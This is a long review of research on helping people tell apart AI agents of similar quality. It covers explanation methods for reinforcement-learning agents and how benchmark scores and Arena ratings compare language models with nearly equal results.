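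Showing the most dramatic disagreements is more likely to mislead people when the agents are close in quality. If one agent is far better, it will probably also do better in most of the dramatic moments. When two agents are nearly equal, each does better in some situations, and either may do better in the most striking one. The search by Du and colleagues might be especially prone to this problem, because it selects unusual scenes regardless of which robot does better in them. The problem was uncommon in their study, but their robots differed considerably in reward.

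A summary could include how often the agents disagree. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) measures agreement as the share of states in which two policies choose the same action, using states sampled from both agents' own play. If the summary reported that two cars agree in 99.99% of states, Blair would know that even a striking clip shows a rare event. But the measure gives every disagreement equal weight, so a harmless lane preference counts as much as a missed exit.

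Agents that behave very differently can also be similar in quality. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes a method that approximates each agent's policy with logical rules and measures how much the rules differ. In one simulation, two agents working towards the same goal had rules almost as different as those of agents on opposing sides, probably because the two had divided the work, with each covering a different landmark.

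None of these user studies included two equally good agents or let people answer that neither was better. A program that always shows the biggest differences it can find will make almost any two agents look very different. Nobody has tested whether this makes viewers too sure that one agent is better.

The algorithm also requires access to both policies, their Q-values, and a simulator that can rewind. Blair is unlikely to get these from rival car makers, although Dillon, the software developer, might have them for a few ready-made models. Someone with that access could learn which agent scores higher more reliably from a large test than from ten clips, so the clips are most useful when the score doesn't capture everything the user cares about. Amitai and Amir give the example of two buyers, one who wants the safest possible car and one who would accept a little more risk to arrive sooner.

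## Agents of similar skill that pursue different aims

Two self-driving cars can be equally competent and still be poor substitutes for each other. Suppose a magazine scores cars out of 100, deducting one point for each minute late and five for each close call. Car A keeps its distance from other vehicles and arrives ten minutes late with no close calls. Car B arrives on time after two close calls. Both score 90, but a buyer who minds close calls twice as much as the magazine does would give Car B only 80.

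A larger test wouldn't help Blair choose between these cars, because it would only confirm that both deserve their 90 points.

Separate scores for lateness and close calls would be enough here, but agents with similar scores on every measure can still differ in important ways. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a submarine that has to weigh the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. Treasures lie on both sides of the map, so two policies with nearly the same scores for value and time can steer in opposite directions. If the waters on the left belonged to a hostile state, a navy would want to know which policy goes there, and neither score would show it.

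Mone and colleagues built a tool that looks for policies with similar scores but very different recorded movements. Among 160 policies for a simulated hopping robot, it picked out two with neighbouring scores, one that lunges forward with large, abrupt actions and one that stays more upright and moves smoothly. On a simulated running robot, the researchers could hardly see any difference between the policies they picked out. For both robots, policies with similar scores usually moved similarly. The researchers inspected the videos themselves and did not run a user study.

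### Three ways to drive on a highway

Amitai and Amir tested whether people can see such differences in a second experiment, with 45 participants and three agents that drive on a simulated highway. All three learned to avoid collisions, but the researchers otherwise rewarded them for different things:

- ClearLane earned reward for driving fast and for keeping a long gap to the vehicle in front.
- SocialDistance earned reward for staying far from the vehicles nearest to it.
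- FastRight earned reward for driving fast and for using the right-most lane, which is at the bottom of the screen.

For each pair of agents, participants answered two questions about which agent showed more of a certain trait. They didn't have to say which was better. The researchers took the correct answers from the reward functions. Every participant saw both HIGHLIGHTS and DISAGREEMENTS summaries.

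The DISAGREEMENTS summaries led to significantly more correct answers about FastRight and SocialDistance than the HIGHLIGHTS summaries did (p = 0.014). This was mostly because every clip in the HIGHLIGHTS summary of SocialDistance happened to show it in the bottom lane, where FastRight is supposed to drive, and people who saw these clips did badly on one of the two questions.

A similar coincidence worked against DISAGREEMENTS when people compared ClearLane with FastRight. In some of the clips, ClearLane had no vehicles in its lane, so it drove faster than FastRight and seemed to give less priority to keeping its distance. On one question about this pair, people did worse with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.187).

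Amitai and Amir conclude that DISAGREEMENTS is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for this task. The results are too mixed to support that, since a non-significant difference between 45 people's answers doesn't show that two methods are equally good. More participants wouldn't help if they all watched the same few unrepresentative clips.

A clip is weaker evidence of an agent's aims than of its mistakes. One clip of a car driving into a wall is enough to reveal a fault. But a car may be in the right-hand lane because it is rewarded for being there, because the other lanes are full, or because it is about to leave the highway. A viewer has to see the car in several kinds of traffic to know which explanation is right.

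The researchers also left out the comparison between ClearLane and SocialDistance because the two agents, which both earned reward for keeping away from other vehicles, were too alike. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people need more detail when two agents have similar aims.

Most participants found the DISAGREEMENTS and HIGHLIGHTS summaries equally beneficial. Among the rest, more people thought DISAGREEMENTS was helpful and free of irrelevant material, but more found HIGHLIGHTS pleasing to watch.

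### Different preferences or less skill?

Two agents can also disagree because one of them is a worse driver. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, criticised an early version of the DISAGREEMENTS method for treating every difference as one of ability. They collect disagreements in the same way, but keep only those that pass three filters:

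1. Both agents are confident. The program converts each agent's Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax that gives most of the total to the highest values. It takes each agent's largest share, and the average of the two must be above 0.8.
2. Both agents value the starting state about equally. The program rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1 and takes the highest one in that state. The two results must differ by less than 0.1.
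3. Both agents do about equally well by their own standards. After at most ten steps, each agent values the state that it has reached itself, and these values must also differ by less than 0.1.

The third filter keeps a kind of disagreement that the DISAGREEMENTS score treats as unimportant. In the earlier example, DISAGREEMENTS gave the choice between the fast lane and the quiet lane an importance of zero. Car A valued its own lane at 0.90 and Car B valued its own at 0.85, a difference of only 0.05, so the disagreement passes the filter. When Car A overtook the truck and nearly missed the exit, its own value for the result was 0.60, compared with Car B's 0.90. That disagreement rightly fails the filter, because it reflects a mistake by Car A.

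Gajcin and colleagues tested the filters on a simulated car that has to merge into a lane occupied by another vehicle. A cautious car slows down and merges behind the other vehicle, while a more aggressive one speeds up and merges in front. They trained a cautious car with no reward for progress along the road and compared it with four cars that differed only in the weight their reward gave to progress.

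| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the cautious car | Disagreements that passed the filters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

The car with a weight of 1 also merged behind the other vehicle, so its slightly different reward had not led to a different strategy. The other three merged in front. No disagreements passed when the researchers compared two cars with the same reward, or a trained car with one that had only a tenth of the training. Yet two fully trained cars with identical rewards disagreed between 1,843 and 2,910 times in 1,000 runs. Most disagreements between competent agents may therefore give no information about either agent's aims.

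These counts give some support to the idea that close competitors need better-chosen explanations. A randomly picked disagreement between the cautious car and the car with a weight of 4 would have about a one in three chance of showing a difference in preferences. With a weight of 2, which made the two cars' aims more similar, the chance would be about one in fifteen.

The shares in the first filter depend on the size of the Q-values, so multiplying all of an agent's rewards by ten would make it look more confident without changing how it drives. The filter also averages the two agents' shares, so one agent can pass with a share of only about 0.6 if the other is almost certain. The researchers tested cars that differed in aims or in ability, but never in both. A fast car that is also slightly clumsy would be a harder and more realistic case.

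The program also produces a written explanation that lists the features whose values differ significantly between the states the two agents end up in. In the published example, the cautious car "prefers states with x smaller, y smaller, h smaller, v smaller, u larger". Blair might work out that v is speed, but x, y, h and u (position, heading and steering angle) would be of little help. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on people.

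### Splitting a Q-value into its parts

Reward decomposition is another way to show what an agent is pursuing. It splits the agent's Q-value by type of reward and usually presents the parts as a bar chart. Suppose two cars overtake the same truck, each with a Q-value of 0.80. Car A's consists of 0.60 for speed and 0.20 for distance from other vehicles, while Car B's consists of 0.15 for speed and 0.65 for distance, because it expects to get clear of the truck. The cars would look the same in a video and have the same total Q-value, but the parts show that they overtake for different reasons. Developers have to build the agent to estimate each part separately, so they can't simply add the chart to a finished product.

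Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested reward bars with 127 people on a highway simulation and 159 on Ms. Pac-Man. Participants saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without bars. Those with bars saw still images, while the others saw short videos. All participants then said which of two rewards mattered more to an agent, or that it was indifferent between them.

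Participants who saw the reward bars did significantly better in both games. Showing moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS instead of random ones helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only for participants who didn't see the bars. Septon and colleagues suggest that the bars may have suited the task too well. This seems right, because participants had to compare two rewards and the bars showed labelled values for those same rewards.

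The researchers also looked at cases where an agent's preferences were nearly equal. One highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The table shows how many people recognised that speeding up mattered more. It also shows the results of a similar question about a Ms. Pac-Man agent that valued eating ghosts slightly more than eating ordinary pills.

| What people saw | Highway: speed over lane changes | Ms. Pac-Man: ghosts over pills |
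|---|---|---|
| Random moments, no bars | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments, no bars | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

Septon and colleagues take this as a sign that combining both kinds of information helps when preferences are close. The highway results fit that reading, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two groups shown bars overlap widely (34–54% and 41–69%). The researchers also report figures for only one of the close comparisons. Another highway agent had the same 8-to-5 split between two rewards, and a third had a 3-to-1 split.

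In Ms. Pac-Man, the choice of moments seems to have mattered more than the bars, perhaps because bars of nearly equal height are hard to rank. But even the best group did slightly worse than random guessing, which would be right one time in three.

The Ms. Pac-Man agents also show that an agent's reward function can be a poor guide to its preferences. An agent with no special weighting concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze is full of them, even though each was worth less than anything else it could eat. Septon and colleagues therefore watched the agents play and checked their Q-values before deciding on the correct answers. In their highway experiment, Amitai and Amir took the correct answers directly from the reward functions, so a participant could have described an agent's driving accurately and still been marked wrong.

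### Showing what the agent decided against

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) tested added detail more directly in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. Their method, COViz, adapts the DISAGREEMENTS approach to a single agent. At a chosen moment, COViz forces the agent to take its second-best action, then lets it drive normally for seven more steps. The viewer sees the resulting path beside the one the agent actually took. If the agent left a clear, fast lane to move to the right, a viewer might conclude that the agent values the right-hand lane more than speed.

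Three highway agents earned different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and using the right-most lane. Participants saw four scenes of each agent and then judged which of two rewards it prioritised. In the first study, each person saw only one kind of explanation. The researchers recruited 147 people and analysed the answers of 115 after excluding those who failed an attention check or rushed. In the second study, which had 49 people after exclusions, each person saw every kind of explanation except scenes alone.

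| What people saw | Participants in study 1 | Correct in study 1 | Correct in study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 27 | 31% | not tested |
| Scenes with the second-best path (COViz) | 30 | 42% | 40% |
| Scenes with reward bars | 31 | 45% | 48% |
| Scenes with both | 27 | 64% | 63% |

Amitai and colleagues describe 42% and 45% as better than random, which only makes sense if participants could choose a third answer, like "indifferent" in the earlier study. Guessing would then be right a third of the time, and participants who saw only the scenes did no better.

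In both studies, participants did significantly better with the combination than in any other condition, while COViz and reward bars did not differ significantly. This is some of the clearest evidence that added detail can help, because everyone who judged a given agent saw the same four moments. The second study alone would be weaker evidence, because the combination always came last and people may have improved with practice, but practice can't explain the first study's result. However, the combined version seems to have also included reward bars for the second-best action, which people with bars alone did not see.

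The paths and the bars may work well together because the bars show the agent's rewards separately, while the paths show what it gives up to get them. The combination helped most with an agent that earned 8 points for being in the right-most lane and 3 for changing lanes. Such an agent often has to change lanes to reach the right-most lane, so it is hard to tell the two preferences apart from its driving alone.

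The benefit also depended on which moments the researchers chose. When they picked moments at random instead, either explanation helped if the moment was informative, but only the combination did better than chance in less informative ones. Choosing moments by differences in Q-values worked badly for COViz because the agent tended to return immediately to its original route, so the two paths looked almost the same.

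Participants didn't particularly like the explanation that helped them most. In the second study, 26 of the 49 ranked the combination last, and 28 ranked COViz first. Satisfaction and confidence did not differ significantly between the conditions in either study.

These results concern an agent's aims, and each question was about a single agent, so a buyer would still have to compare two sets of answers. Reward bars also don't show how well an agent drives, since they are only the agent's own estimates.

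### Naming the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of explanation on a harder version of this task in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four goals: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and then ghosts, to survive, and to lose a life as quickly as possible. The 100 participants saw a game situation with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

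| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| A forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| A description in words of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| A saliency map of what influenced the next action | 22.5% |

Only the video was clearly better than guessing for every goal, probably because a single move can fit several goals. An agent that turns away from a ghost might have survival as its goal, or it might be staying alive to eat more dots. Seeing what it does next helps rule out some of these goals. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, though, because the explanations also differed in format, and some participants found the instructions or the explanations confusing.

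Even with the video, people often confused goals that lead to similar play. They recognised the agent that hunted ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the one that ate dots only 40.5% of the time. Of the 100 answers about the dot-eating agent, 46 wrongly named energy pills and ghosts. Only 45 of 100 answers about the agent that was trying to lose a life were correct.

The reward forecast, by contrast, made the agent that was trying to lose a life the easiest to identify, with 50.5% accuracy, because only that agent's forecast included negative rewards. For the other three goals, people did little better than guessing.

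People also identified one goal, survival, 46.5% of the time from the description of the next action. This is weak evidence that the description helped, because they chose survival disproportionately often, in 144 of 400 answers, and were right in only about a third of those. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

People's confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right only when they watched the video, where 60.3% of "very confident" answers were correct, compared with 31.2% of "unconfident" ones. With the description of the next action, 20.8% of "very confident" answers were correct. That figure is rough because there were only 48 such answers, but it gives no reason to trust a choice because the person felt very confident.

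Someone choosing an explanation therefore needs some idea of what difference to look for. A reward forecast could show Blair that a car predicts a penalty, but not whether two cars that both predict high rewards get them from speed or from safety. Reward bars could show this directly if the developers had trained the cars with separate rewards for speed and safety.

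## Language models with nearly equal scores

Dillon, the developer who wants a ready-made model for an application, would probably choose today among language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. Many also work as agents that run programs and edit files. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking, so companies compete more on cost, reliability and usefulness.

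Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, combines nine tests into one score called the Intelligence Index. In mid-November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. GPT-6.2 Astra followed at 62. Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) puts Gemini 4 Neon at 61 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Fable's lead depends on a setting for how much effort the model puts into each task. One step below the maximum, it ties with Astra at 62, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

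One point on this index is a small difference. Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the nine tests, has 70 tasks and counts for 15% of the total, according to Artificial Analysis's published methodology. A model that solved five more of those tasks would gain about a point overall.

### The same total from different strengths

The size of the gap between two models depends on the test, as it did for the tic-tac-toe agents. At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53. Four weeks later, the company added two tests to the index, upgraded three and removed three others. On the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra 57 and Argon 50. Dillon might have treated the two models as interchangeable in September and clearly different in October, though there was no sign that either had changed.

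Two models can also reach similar totals in different ways. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 58 and 57 on the new version, but each was ahead on some of the tests:

| Test | Subject | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 46% | 42% |
| HLE-Diamond | Reasoning and knowledge questions | 68% | 64% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 59% | 63% |
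| CritPt v2, hard questions | Research-level physics | 61% | 72% |

The physics test has only 40 questions, so the 11-point gap amounts to four or five of them. Astra also got its 72% at a lower effort setting than the one used for its total score. Six models led at least one of the nine tests, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored only 46 overall.

A simple way to give Dillon more detail is to split the total score into parts. Raschka's (2026) online gallery of language-model designs lists four category scores beside each total. Mistral Large 4, for example, has a total of 26 and scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge and reasoning. If Dillon's application summarises business documents, the knowledge-work score matters more than the total.

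A model's total score can rise while it gets worse at the task a user needs. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than its predecessor. On a separate index for coding agents, it scored 3 points lower because it more often omitted key facts from its answers on one test. Scores also leave out cost and speed. Neon and Carbon are one point apart, but Neon takes about 21 minutes per task and Carbon about 36.

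Scores on other indexes are also close. The research group Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on its scale and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that the order reverses for software engineering, where Fable scores 167 and Astra 164.

### How votes become ratings

The website Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site's published code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single number for its strength. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the chance that model A's answer beats model B's is

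P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>) ÷ 400))

where R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are the two ratings. The program looks for the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. Two models don't have to meet for this to work, because their results against shared opponents also count.

The expected win rate depends only on the difference between two ratings. For a lead of 10 points, it is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−10 ÷ 400)), or 51.4%. The table gives the expected win rate for other gaps, ignoring ties.

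| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 26 | 53.7% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

At the end of November 2026, the first model on Arena's main leaderboard led the tenth by 26 points. Someone comparing answers from those two would prefer the tenth-ranked model's about 46 times in 100. Dillon could hardly notice a 10-point gap between two models by trying them both. By the standard applied earlier to the tic-tac-toe agents, detecting a gap that small reliably would take about 7,500 votes.

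Two models with nearly equal scores can still give very different answers. Suppose that half of all requests are about programming, and that one model beats the other on 80% of those but only 23% of the rest. It wins 51.5% overall, about what a 10-point lead would give, but it is clearly the better choice for a programmer.

### What a ranking hides

Arena publishes a margin of error with each rating, based on a 95% confidence interval. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology news site, lists these ratings for 23–29 November:

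| Rank | Model | Rating | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 1517–1537 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 1515–1525 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 ± 8 | 1504–1520 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1512 ± 6 | 1506–1518 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 1501–1513 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 1500–1508 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 1500–1506 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 ± 8 | 1494–1510 |
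| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 ± 5 | 1497–1507 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 1497–1505 |

Carbon's range overlaps with those of the next three models, so it could be fourth. Opus 4.7, in tenth place, could also be fourth. Someone who reads only the first two columns sees ten distinct places and misses the overlap. Arena now prints a "rank spread" beside each rank to show the best and worst place a model could have. In Arena's table for conversations with several turns, the model in eighth place has a spread from 3rd to 30th.

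Ranks can also change when ratings don't. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1503 in three consecutive weekly summaries by IT之家. It ranked sixth for 9–15 November, eighth the following week, after two new models had entered above it, and seventh the week after that.

Overlapping ranges don't prove that two models are equal, however. Carbon's range overlaps slightly with Muse Wonder's, but Carbon's true rating is unlikely to be at the bottom of its range while Muse Wonder's is at the top. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(10² + 6²), or about 12 points. The measured difference is 15, so Carbon is probably ahead. Treating an overlap as a tie is too cautious when comparing a single pair, but someone who checks all 45 pairs in the table should expect a few false differences.

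The margins only cover chance variation in the votes, so Dillon can't tell from them whether the voters wanted the same things from a model. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index but is eighth on Arena's main leaderboard, where its rating implies it beats Carbon 46% of the time. On Arena's leaderboard for building web pages, a version of Fable at a slightly lower effort setting is 53 points ahead of Carbon, which implies a win rate of 58%.

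### Showing how two models differ

These scores show how often one model does better, but not what it does differently. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that helps developers find those differences. It starts from an automatic evaluation, in which two models answer the same prompts and a judge, usually another language model, picks the better answer and gives reasons. A table shows each prompt with both answers side by side. Next to it, charts summarise when one model does better, why, and how the two models' answers differ. To show why, the tool groups similar reasons given by the judge, so a developer might learn that one model wins mostly because its answers are more concise.

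This is a contrastive explanation, like the paired clips of Frogger agents, but it also shows how common each kind of difference is. A developer who sees one striking failure in the table can check whether it is isolated or part of a large group. However, the quality of the reasons depends on the judge that wrote them.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) looks for differences in style, such as a friendlier or more formal tone, which its creators call vibes. The program proposes candidate traits from a sample of paired answers. In the standard set-up it does this three times, with 20 samples each time, and keeps the ten traits that best separate the two models. It then tests them on answers it hasn't seen, in three ways:

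- Do judges agree about which answer shows more of a trait? The measure is Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by luck. If two judges agree 80% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.
- Can the traits predict which model wrote an answer?
- Can they predict which answer people preferred?

The last two questions are easy to confuse. A model that begins every answer with a greeting would be easy to identify, but the greeting might not affect which answer people choose. VibeCheck could still rank this habit near the top of its list, because it picks traits by how well they separate the models. A trait that predicts preference is more useful to Dillon, as long as Dillon's taste resembles the voters'.

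Both tools date from 2024, and the models have changed a lot since then. Researchers are still working on the problem. For example, *Token Signatures of Code* (2026) compares how different language models write code.

VibeCheck's tests measure how well its traits predict which model wrote an answer and how people vote, but not whether reading the list of traits helps people choose a better model. Arena's votes can't be used to test this either, because voters compare two answers with no explanation that varies between groups. To vary both the quality gap and the level of detail in the explanation, a researcher could use Arena's ratings to pick pairs of models, say 10, 50 and 200 points apart, and show people the answers alone, with a list of typical differences, or with the models' own reasoning.

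### When a model explains its own answer

Unlike the game-playing agents, language models can also describe their reasoning in words. But a model's explanation may leave out what produced its answer, so comparing two models by their explanations may be misleading.

In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (2025), Siegel, Heess and colleagues tested this with 62 models. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. If it did, a faithful explanation should mention the inserted word. They made 20,000 insertions for each of three sets of questions.

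An older test counts only how many of the words that mattered appear in the explanation. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question, even though this doesn't show which words mattered. Siegel and colleagues therefore measure the correlation between whether a word mattered and whether it appeared in the explanation. The invented example below has 100 insertions, 20 of which changed the answer.

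| Explanations | Mentioned, of 20 words that mattered | Mentioned, of 80 that didn't | Score on older test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 8 | 50% | 0.42 |
| Long | 16 | 40 | 80% | 0.24 |
| Repeat the whole question | 20 | 80 | 100% | none |

The long explanations mention more of what mattered, but also so much else that a reader has more trouble picking it out.

Siegel and colleagues found a similar trade-off in practice when they compared models trained to follow instructions with models that imitated explanations written by people. Neither kind was clearly more faithful, and the differences were often due to length, since longer explanations mentioned more of the words that mattered and more of those that didn't. Larger models did better on the correlation measure, which is some reason to hope that today's leading models are more faithful than the ones tested, which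 had at most 72 billion parameters. Mentioning a word is a crude sign of having explained its effect. The questions were short, so the study doesn't show how faithful an agent's account of an hour's work would be.

If Dillon compares a model that writes long explanations with one that writes short ones, the length alone may make the first model seem more open about its reasoning. Dillon can test an explanation with the researchers' method. If a model's explanation gives late deliveries as the reason for rejecting a supplier, Dillon can remove the late deliveries from the file and see whether the model still rejects the supplier.

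## When more explanation does not help

In several experiments, researchers added detail to an explanation and found that people did no better. Most of these experiments did not involve choosing between agents, so they are limited evidence about how people compare agents of similar quality.

### Saliency maps on top of well-chosen clips

Huber and colleagues ran the experiment most directly relevant to choosing an agent, varying two kinds of detail at once. Participants saw either clips picked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or clips taken at random from the agent's play. Half of each group also saw saliency maps. Every summary had five clips, so the number of clips can't explain any difference between the groups.

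The maps tinted green the parts of the video that had influenced the agent's choice. To make a map, a program starts with the Q-value of the chosen action and works backwards through the neural network, dividing that value among the units that produced it until every pixel has a share. If Blair's car had a Q-value of 0.90 for leaving the highway, the pixels showing the exit sign might receive 0.50, a nearby truck 0.30 and the rest of the scene 0.10.

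The three agents played Ms. Pac-Man and had the same amount of training but different rewards. One received the ordinary game score, one received reward only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Their average game scores over 10,000 recorded steps determined which agent in each pair was better. For each of the three pairs, the 133 participants chose which agent should play on their behalf, and they earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

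| Clips | Correct without saliency maps | Correct with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 71% |

Without maps, replacing random clips with better ones raised the success rate by 16 percentage points (p = 0.014). Adding maps to the random clips raised it by 11 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062), and adding them to the better clips made almost no difference. Huber and colleagues conclude that the choice of clips mattered more than the maps.

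That is probably right, but the contrast is less clear than it sounds. Among people who saw maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips had an advantage of only 6 points over random clips (p = 0.18). Everyone who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips saw the same ones, whereas there were ten sets of random clips, so one especially revealing clip could account for part of the advantage.

Participants also had to describe each agent's strategy and pick up to three objects that mattered most to it. The choice of clips made a larger difference in this task, and the maps may have lowered scores. People who saw random clips averaged 1.50 for the objects they picked, and those who saw the same clips with maps averaged 0.73. The researchers tested only whether maps improved scores, so they report this drop as non-significant (p = 0.965). Testing whether maps lowered scores would have given a p-value of about 0.04, but the study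 made so many comparisons that the drop could still be due to chance.

The maps may have helped people describe the agents' strategies. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, those with maps wrote somewhat better descriptions (p = 0.088), mainly because they noticed that the agents attended to the area around Pac-Man. But all the agents did this, so noticing it would not have helped anyone choose between them.

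Many participants seem to have ignored the maps, since they rarely mentioned the green highlighting when they explained their choices between agents. Others may have misread it. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good if its attention was spread across the screen, because they assumed it was taking more into account, when it actually hadn't yet learned what was important. The maps also didn't reflect some differences between actions. If one car brakes for a truck and another swerves into it, a map that highlights the truck in both cases won't show Blair which car to buy.

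The few participants with a background in AI did better with the maps. They averaged 2.25 and 2.5 correct comparisons out of three in the two groups with maps, against 1.6 in the group that saw only HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Each average comes from only four or five people, but the pattern fits the idea that how well an explanation helps someone tell similar agents apart depends partly on that person. Because the overall result was weak, Septon and colleagues tried reward bars instead.

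Saliency maps can help when agents differ in what they attend to. In an experiment in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), people watched two agents play the brick-breaking game Breakout. One agent relied on green dots that the researchers had added to the screen as hints. After watching the same videos again with saliency maps, 58.1% of participants correctly chose the other agent as having the more robust strategy. Many said they had changed their minds after seeing the first agent focus on the dots. Everyone saw the maps second, so watching twice may have helped too, but the maps revealed a difference that was hard to see from the play alone.

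Adding more kinds of clip can also backfire. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested summaries that included one clip for each type of moment its program could detect. People who saw these summaries were less confident in their answers about the agents than people who saw any other summary. They also underestimated the agents' performance, because half of the clips showed rare situations or moments when the agent was uncertain.

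### When a contrast is extra work

Contrastive explanations worked well in the Frogger experiment, where people had to choose between two agents. They did worse in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022), where people had to predict a single agent's next move in a maze.

Participants saw the agent's policy as a decision tree, a diagram of yes-or-no questions that lead to an action. Every branch of a complete tree ended in one of the agent's five possible moves. In a contrastive tree, some branches ended in an instruction to do the same as Alice, an imaginary player whose rule participants had memorised. Alice moved up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and stayed put if something blocked the way.

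Each participant used both kinds of tree in two sizes, small (four or five endpoints) and large (nine or ten). The researchers recruited 87 people but excluded 36 who failed the practice questions, so the results apply to people who are fairly comfortable reading such diagrams.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
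| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | no significant difference |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | no significant difference |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | complete |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | complete |

None of the differences in accuracy were significant. Participants were faster with complete trees in two of the four cases, and they never did significantly better with contrastive trees, even when those were half the size. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind may have been an extra burden. They also expect contrastive trees to do better against complete trees that are too large to follow, as they would be for most real agents.

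This doesn't contradict the Frogger result. A contrast saves effort when the reader wants to know how two agents differ, but it adds a step when the reader wants to know something else. Suppose Blair owns Car A and learns that Car B drives the same way except that it moves over earlier for exits. That is very useful for deciding whether to switch. But to predict what Car B will do on a roundabout, Blair first has to remember what Car A does there.

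### Full explanations and shorter ones

A contrast can also shorten a written explanation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studied belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs that store goals, plans for reaching them, and beliefs about the world. They can explain an action by listing the beliefs, goals and preferences that led to it.

In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the office kitchen. The full explanation has six parts: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a card was available, Ann was not in her office (which has better coffee), it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If someone asks why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two parts remain: it had its own card, and it preferred to use it.

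Winikoff tested full and contrastive explanations on people, using descriptions of three scenarios for a pancake-making robot and three for a search-and-rescue drone. After exclusions, 104 people remained in three groups, which read full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. At the end, everyone saw both kinds of explanation for all six scenarios and said which they preferred.

People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the last two. The groups didn't differ significantly in how they rated the quality of the explanations or whether the level of detail was right. One contrastive explanation may have been unpopular because it answered the wrong question, explaining why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it but leaving out that the pancake was ready to flip.

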